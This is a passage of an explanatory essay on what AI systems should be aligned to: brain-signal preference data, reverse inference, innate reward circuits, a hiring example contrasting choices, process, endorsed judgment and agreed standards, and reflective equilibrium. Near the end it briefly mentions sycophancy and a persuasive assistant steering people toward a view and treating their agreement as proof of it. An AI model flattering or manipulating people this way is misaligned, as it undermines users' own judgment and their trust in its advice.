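A more informative experiment would test whether brain activity predicts something that the label can't contain, such as later regret. Suppose 1,000 people choose between two recipes while wearing an EEG cap, cook the one they chose, and say a week later whether they would choose it again. Suppose 200 say they would not, and the decoder had marked 200 choices as doubtful. If people regretted 80 of those, the rate of regret would be 40% among the doubtful choices and 15% among the rest. The brain signal would then add information to the label. It would also have to predict regret better than response times or a question about confidence, and work for people whose recordings weren't in the training data.

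Some evidence suggests that brain activity can contain information that choices lack. In a 2017 study, Alexander Genevsky, Carolyn Yoon and Brian Knutson scanned people's brains while they decided whether to fund projects on a crowdfunding website. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain, helped forecast which projects later raised enough money from the public, while the participants' own choices did not. The result held in a second experiment. Comparing brain activity with choices is the right kind of test, but here the brain activity predicted what other people would pay for, not whether anyone was glad they had paid.

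### Wanting, liking and endorsing

Even a signal that improved on the label might measure the wrong thing. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting, which is being drawn to something, from liking, which is the pleasure of having it. The two usually go together, but experiments can separate them. After researchers destroyed the brain cells that supply dopamine, rats no longer sought food and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips when they tasted sugar, as healthy rats do. Mice bred to have unusually high dopamine levels pursued sweet food more eagerly without showing more signs of enjoying it.

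The owner of the smart pantry may want the Doritos intensely, enjoy them only moderately and wish the bag had been smaller. A decoder trained on what the owner grabs would mainly learn about wanting, while one trained on ratings the owner gives while eating might better capture liking. A pantry that used either decoder could keep ordering large bags. People can also endorse things they neither want nor enjoy, such as blunt criticism of a business plan before they invest their savings in it.

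Headsets are poorly suited to measuring wanting and liking because much of the circuitry for both lies deep in the brain. fNIRS reaches only the brain's outer layers, and EEG mainly detects activity near the surface. In their first fNIRS report, Santaniello and colleagues present their method as a way to use the "intrinsic human reward system", but they recorded from the area behind the forehead.

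### What an active brain region can reveal

In 2006 the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack analysed a common mistake in brain research, which is to infer a mental state from activity in a region associated with it. The strength of such an inference depends on how often the region is active in other states:

P(state | activity) = P(activity | state) × P(state) / P(activity).

Broca's area is well known for its role in language. In the database Poldrack examined, it was active in 19% of comparisons involving language and 8% of the others. If a task has a 50% chance of involving language, activity in Broca's area raises that chance only to 69%.

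Claims about what people love or value are especially prone to this mistake. In 2011 a marketing consultant argued in the *New York Times* that people literally love their iPhones, on the grounds that the phones activated a brain region called the insula. Poldrack and more than 40 other neuroscientists replied that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain-imaging studies.

This criticism applies less to decoders, because they combine signals from many places and researchers can measure their error rate on new recordings. But a decoder distinguishes only the states it was trained on. In the image experiment, many unsatisfactory images violated a clear instruction, such as how many objects to show, so the decoder may have detected that people noticed a mismatch. It might wrongly classify people as dissatisfied if they noticed the mismatch but liked the image anyway.

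Error-related potentials have the same limitation, because they depend on what a person expects. A passenger who wrongly believes the hospital is on the left may react to a correct right turn as if it were a mistake. Their brain activity would accurately show that they perceived an error, but the error would be in their belief about the route.

### Copying the sources of human values

More ambitious proposals aim to discover how brains come to have values, rather than what people think of an AI's output, so that developers can build a similar process into AI. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* argues that the least explored part of this problem is the brain's training signals, the internal rewards and penalties that shape what it learns. Its author has suggested since 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised signals of this kind.

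The essay gives much of the credit for recent progress to Steve Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher. Byrnes thinks that most of what people know and care about is learned, but that the learning depends on innate circuits, roughly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. For example, a child may be born with reactions to other people's distress and approval, and through years of experience with them come to believe that people should return lost wallets. Byrnes wants researchers to work out what triggers these reactions and how they lead to moral behaviour. According to Byrnes, neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on how the brain learns from rewards, but have hardly studied what it finds rewarding in social life.

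Other researchers hope to infer the brain's reward functions by comparing brains with artificial networks trained on the same tasks, by comparing species, or by using inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning needs assumptions about how people plan, just as it does when applied to ordinary behaviour.

This work could explain why people have values at all, which preference labels can't do. But an innate reward is not a value that anyone endorses. The brain's reward for salty, fatty food helped cause the pantry owner's problem. Human social instincts also contribute to favouritism and war. Supporters accept this and propose copying only some instincts, but to choose them, a developer would already need a view about which human traits are good.

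The science is also at an early stage. Marblestone and Payne write in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that nobody has mapped the complete reward circuitry of any mammal. Researchers have mapped pieces of the brain's outer layer of about a cubic millimetre, but these leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. Marblestone and Payne see this as a reason to invest in better maps. Byrnes says that if his account of the brain is wrong, the safety ideas built on it should be thrown out too.

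### Cost and mental privacy

Laboratory recordings are slow and expensive, which makes them hard to use for collecting preference data today. Zhang and colleagues needed about an hour and a half in a laboratory to collect 130 judgments from each person. The contractors who compared robot clips in 2017 worked at a pace that would produce 130 choices in less than 11 minutes. EEG and fNIRS decoders also usually need calibration for each new person. Webcams and mouse tracking are much cheaper, but Chang and colleagues had to remove 24 of their 83 workers after checking data quality.

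Brain recordings pose different privacy risks from ordinary labels, because annotators decide what to disclose when they write down a reason but have little control over what a recording contains. An employer could use the same recording to look for fatigue or inattention, and a company that kept it could analyse it years later with a better decoder than the one the annotator agreed to. Zhang and colleagues call for encryption, informed consent and protection against unauthorised decoding. Chang and colleagues warn that their results might encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent.

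Some governments have begun to regulate brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. California's definition excludes information inferred from non-neural sources, so a preference inferred from someone's mouse movements doesn't count as neural data, although other privacy rules may apply.

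## Should an AI follow how people decide or how they think they should decide?

Suppose a researcher could record every step of a person's decision. The record would include shortcuts, prejudices and lapses of attention, and nothing in it would mark them as mistakes. An AI trained to reproduce the whole process would reproduce them too, so someone still has to decide which parts of the process the AI should follow.

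Keswani and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who claims to value varied educational backgrounds but strongly favours degrees from elite universities. Suppose the manager skims the first line of each CV for a famous university and reads on only if there is one. Until now, every applicant has put their university on the first line. Then four people apply for a job.

| Applicant | First line of CV | Rest of the application | Score on a work test |
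|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Current job | Elite degree, mentioned on page two | 74 |
| Beth | Two-week summer course at an elite university | Degree from a local college | 68 |
| Chidi | Degree from a local college | Ran a shop for six years, unlike anyone on the team | 79 |
| Dana | Degree from a large state university | Similar background to most of the team | 83 |

### Four possible targets

An AI that helps with hiring could recommend any of the four, depending on what its developer wants it to follow.

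| Target | What the AI follows | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The choices | People with elite degrees got the job in the past | Amir |
| The process behind them | The manager reads on only if the first line names an elite university | Beth |
| The endorsed judgment | With time to read everything, the manager would pick a capable person who broadens the team | Chidi |
| A socially agreed standard | The company and its staff have agreed that the best score on an anonymous test wins | Dana |

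The first two versions of the AI would have agreed about every earlier applicant, so the manager's past choices couldn't show which one the developer had built. A recording of the manager's eye movements could show that, but no recording could show which applicant the AI should recommend.

The manager may not endorse what they profess. They may have praised varied backgrounds to sound good, or they may decide on reflection that elite degrees do predict good work. Keswani and colleagues suggest showing the manager the conflict, asking why it exists, and letting them choose whether to change the AI's model or their own decisions. They acknowledge there is little evidence about how best to do this.

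### How researchers define values

Research on aligning AI with human values rarely specifies a target. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues reviewed 94 papers on the subject for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026). They started from four influential papers, including the main RLHF studies led by Christiano, Ouyang and Bai, and looked for later work that cited them. At least two readers assessed each paper. In the table, kappa measures how much the readers agreed, with 0 meaning no more than expected by chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

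| Finding | Share of papers | Readers' agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't define or describe values | 79% | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% | 0.54 |
| Trains AI to maximise a numerical measure of value | 87% | 84.2% | 0.37 |
| Doesn't say which group's values it means | 91% | 80.1% | 0.30 |

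Kappa tends to be low when most papers get the same answer, so it may understate the agreement. Still, the readers agreed less about whether a paper defines values than about any other finding in the table. The sample is also skewed towards papers that use preferences, because papers that cite RLHF studies are likely to use RLHF. The review only covers papers up to 2024, so it leaves out most of the recent work on alternatives.

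A paper can describe a useful way to train a model without defining values. But a developer who uses preferences as a stand-in for values has in effect chosen to make the model follow how people decide, which in the hiring example means picking Amir.

### Reasoning as the user would with more time

Keswani and colleagues prefer the third target. They argue that many people want an AI that reasons as they would with enough time and information, and that describes its reasoning truthfully, especially when the stakes are high. A doctor deciding which patient gets a kidney might want an AI that decides as the doctor would when calm and rested.

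One argument for this is that people find familiar reasoning easier to understand, which would help them notice when an AI is going wrong. Nobody has tested this directly, but in one study dermatologists placed more trust in an AI that diagnosed skin cancer when its explanations overlapped more with their own. Another argument is that some people want an AI that acts for them to do the right thing for the right reasons.

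To find out what people want, Keswani and colleagues surveyed 150 Americans online. They described three kinds of AI:

- Process-hidden AI can't accurately explain how it reached its answer.
- Machine-reasoning AI explains itself accurately, but its reasoning can feel foreign and differs greatly from the person's own.
- Human-reasoning AI explains itself accurately and approaches a problem as a thoughtful, informed person would.

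When participants were told to assume that all three AIs were equally accurate, 86.6% could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the human-reasoning AI. A statistically significant majority preferred human reasoning for five of the 16 uses in the survey, including medical allocation, bail, choosing military targets and advice on moral dilemmas. People tended to prefer machine reasoning for fixing software, analysing investment risk and spotting credit card fraud.

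The wording probably helped the human-reasoning AI, because "thoughtful" and "informed" sound better than "foreign". The description also refers to how a thoughtful person would reason, not how the participant would. Later questions about self-driving cars and kidney allocation are closer to the researchers' position. More than a quarter of participants called it essential that the AI decide as they would with sufficient time and information, and another quarter called it very desirable.

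Participants also rated, on a scale from 0 to 5, how much several features would increase their trust in an AI, first for low-stakes decisions and then for high-stakes ones. The table shows how much the average rating rose from low-stakes to high-stakes decisions.

| Feature of the AI | Rise when the stakes are high |
|---|---|
| Gives a clear explanation | 0.80 |
| Corrects errors and biases the person is prone to | 0.76 |
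| Is accurate and reliable | 0.65 |
| Lets the person adjust how it decides | 0.55 |
| Decides as the person would with time and information | 0.37 |

Higher stakes made every feature more important, but had the least effect on the one central to the researchers' position. People seem to want an AI that corrects their errors at least as much as one that resembles them. The survey is a useful first test, but its participants were all American and chose between hypothetical systems. People who had to give up some accuracy to get familiar reasoning might choose differently.

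### Helping people reach reflective equilibrium

The philosopher John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state a person reaches by adjusting their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. For example, someone who believes in keeping promises but approves of breaking one to save a life might revise either the principle or the judgment.

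Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, use the term more loosely. They mean the choice someone would make after carefully considering all the information available at the time. The choice can still turn out badly, because nobody can consider events that haven't happened yet. Ludwig and colleagues write a person's error as

ε(X) = D(X) − D*(X),

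where X is the person's situation and preferences, D is what they choose and D* is what they would choose in reflective equilibrium. Economists who rely on revealed preference assume that ε is close to zero. Those who favour nudges, which steer people by changing how options are presented, assume that most people err in the same direction.

Suppose two workers each put 3% of their pay into a pension. One has a secure job and, on reflection, would save 8%. The other is about to lose their home and, on reflection, would save nothing. Their employer then makes 6% the default for both, and neither opts out.

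| Worker | Saves at first | Would save on reflection | Error at first, in percentage points | Error after the nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure job | 3% | 8% | −5 | −2 |
| Facing eviction | 3% | 0% | +3 | +6 |

The nudge helps the first worker and harms the second. Ludwig and colleagues would instead have an algorithm help each person work out what is right for them. They base this idea on an early version of the Save More Tomorrow savings programme, in which a human adviser discussed each worker's finances with them. Of the workers who met the adviser, 28% raised their savings at once, 56% chose to start at their next pay rise and 16% chose no increase.

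An algorithm could also remove misunderstandings that others mistake for preferences. In New York City, 47% of people who received a summons for a low-level offence failed to appear in court. When researchers moved the time and place to the top of the form, failures to appear fell by seven percentage points, so some people had probably misread the form rather than chosen to skip court.

Unlike Keswani and colleagues, Ludwig and colleagues care about the outcome of a decision rather than how someone reaches it. They would let an algorithm do much of the thinking, so an AI could recommend Chidi through calculations that the hiring manager wouldn't recognise.

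Ludwig and colleagues suggest testing whether people have reached reflective equilibrium by giving a small random sample of users new information and different framings of the decision. People in equilibrium should be less likely to change their choice. They call this test imperfect. A manager who stubbornly insists on elite degrees would pass without having reflected, and someone who has thought hard but finds two options equally good might fail.

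*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) applies a similar idea to training AI. A language model guides people through a conversation about their values before they say how an AI should act. The paper cites consumer research in which prompting people to think about trade-offs led to more stable preferences.

### Standards for each role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI should not ultimately serve people's preferences, even those people have reflected on. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are evidence of those values.

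A ranking doesn't include a person's reasons for it, which makes it hard to extend to new situations in a way the person would endorse.

Second, people can't always rank their options. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. If the two were equally good, a small improvement to either, such as an extra $100, would make it the better option, but often the person still can't rank them. A numerical score can't represent this, because if r(A) = r(B), any improved version of A must score higher than B.

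Third, preferences change. When people change their preferences because they learned something, an AI can reasonably follow the better-informed ones. But preferences also change through drift, a new way of life or adaptation to oppression. The later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones, so the AI can't choose between them on that basis.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by everyone it affects. A good assistant, for example, admits uncertainty about what the person wants, helps them make hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, lets their values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others.

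They point out that RLHF already works partly this way, because annotators who judge which answer is more helpful or less harmful are applying a standard, not saying which answer they would enjoy. If most users said they would enjoy an AI that reproduced copyrighted stories, this wouldn't settle whether it should do so. One option is to give copyright holders a veto.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a score from preferences can be reasonable for tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, because people usually know how to weigh price against quality or time against comfort. But a hiring manager's choice also affects the applicants, which is a good reason to let an agreed standard limit what the manager can ask for, even after the manager has reflected carefully.

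People may disagree about how they should decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreeing on a few rules is easier than agreeing on one scale for everything people value. They add that people can use different AI systems where a system hardly affects anyone else, and that otherwise an AI could follow rules people would agree to if they negotiated. This last reply is weaker, because whoever works out what people would agree to could favour their own side.

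Real negotiations also have drawbacks. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) warns that they place the burden of explaining values on the affected groups and depend on institutions that some communities lack. The groups with the least time and money might therefore have the least influence on the standard.

### Recording values with their reasons

Edelman and colleagues propose changing how developers represent values. Their "thick models of value" record values together with the reasons for them and their social context. The name comes from philosophy, where "bad" is a thin concept because it conveys little about what is wrong, while "cruel" is a thick one because people use it both to describe and to condemn.

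A thin record of the hiring manager's view might include only that they prefer Chidi to Amir. A thicker one would add that they want colleagues who notice problems the rest of the team misses, and that they think running a shop teaches this. An AI could apply the thicker record to an applicant who had been a nurse, and a colleague could dispute it by asking whether shopkeepers really notice more.

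Economists have tried to repair preferences by removing the effects of error or addiction, which some call "laundering" them. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone has to decide what counts as an error or as full information, and that this can't be worked out from the preferences themselves.

They also criticize values written as ordinary text. An AI told to be helpful might be asked for the answers to a take-home exam. It could supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers, and each could count as helpful. Anthropic's newer constitution partly answers this criticism by giving reasons for its guidance, but it still relies on a model to interpret those reasons correctly.

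Thick models restrict what can count as a value without choosing people's values for them. Edelman and colleagues describe four kinds of restriction:

- The model can limit what a value may be about, for example by excluding things people want only as a means to something else, such as wealth.
- It can require a connection to real life, such as a community that actually follows the norm.
- It can ask whether a value or norm does its job, for example by helping people with different interests live together.
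- It can require a new value to improve on an old one. Someone torn between honesty and tact might adopt respect for the listener, which explains when each matters more.

These restrictions aren't neutral, since a miser who values wealth for its own sake might object to the first, and people who want to reform their community might object to the second. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They also leave open whether an AI agent guided by such values would act in ways people endorse.

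### Is accuracy enough?

Some critics argue that if an AI reliably gives the right answer, it doesn't matter whether it reasons like its user. Keswani and colleagues agree that accuracy is among the most important qualities of an AI and that many uses don't require human-like reasoning. They claim only that some people want such reasoning for some decisions, and that developers should be able to provide it.

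For decisions about values, a more basic reply is that accuracy requires a standard. We can check a forecast against the weather, but an AI that predicts 95% of the hiring manager's choices is accurate only if those choices are the target. It would score poorly against the manager's endorsed judgment. Keswani and colleagues, who asked people to rank AI systems for life-and-death decisions, defined accuracy as matching what the person would decide with enough time and information. An AI that met that standard would already be following the third target.

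Critics also argue that human-like reasoning would make AI less accurate, or that learning how one person thinks would take too much data. Keswani and colleagues see no reason in principle why accuracy must suffer. The readable models that Cousins and colleagues fitted to kidney decisions predicted choices about as well as less readable ones. To address the data problem, Keswani and colleagues suggest starting with narrow tasks and asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. That is plausible for kidney allocation but much harder for a general assistant.

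### Who decides what someone would endorse?

An AI that follows what people would want on reflection might override what they ask for now. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI may resist someone's stated preferences for the sake of their longer-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. The definition could come from the person, their community, an AI company, a democratic institution or some combination.

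Ludwig and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by leaving the choice to the person. In a classic study, students imagined running a company that had spent $9 million on a new plane and needed another $1 million to finish it, although a rival had already built a better one. Of these students, 85% would have spent the money. When the question didn't mention the earlier spending, most would not. Ludwig and colleagues put the problem to GPT-4o, which advised ignoring the money already spent, but someone could read this advice and still decide to finish the plane.

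Advice is less paternalistic than acting on someone's behalf, but it isn't neutral, because an assistant has to choose which considerations to mention. A persuasive assistant could lead people to a view and then treat their agreement as proof that they held it all along. The risk grows as the algorithm does more of the reflecting, because the person has fewer chances to object. Edelman and colleagues list as an open problem how to distinguish genuine help with moral questions from subtle manipulation.

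Even a sincere, well-informed judgment can be unjust. The hiring manager might think for a month and still prefer people from their old university. *Justice After Identity* (2026) therefore treats preferences as evidence about how an AI should behave but not as the final standard. It calls for a procedure to evaluate preferences, settle conflicts between them and distinguish legitimate differences from preventable harm.

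In practice, AI companies make many of these decisions, and they have a commercial reason to give users what they want in the moment. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) considers the objection that this incentive makes its proposal unrealistic, and replies that the harms of following preferences, such as sycophancy and declining trust in institutions, could eventually create pressure for change. That is possible, but users who enjoy flattery may not notice the harm.

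### What if reflection doesn't settle the question?

People who think longer don't always settle on one answer. They may reach different conclusions depending on which argument they hear first, or change their minds again years later. *Constructive Alignment* measures endorsement by asking whether a person, looking back at the end of a chosen period, would have preferred a different course that was readily available. The result depends on the length of the period. A manager who makes an unusual hire might regret it after three months of training the person but be glad of it after three years.

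An AI can still learn from reflection that leaves a question partly open. Keswani and colleagues describe research on military medics, who decide which casualties to treat first. The medics were willing to delegate these decisions to colleagues who would accept more or less personal risk than they would, as long as the difference stayed within a professional range. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions often refused to delegate to colleagues who put their own group first.

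The hiring manager may likewise never settle how to weigh a varied background against a higher test score. If so, an AI could present both Chidi and Dana as reasonable choices and explain how they differ. It could still reject a two-week summer course as a reason to hire Beth, since few managers would defend that reason once they noticed it.
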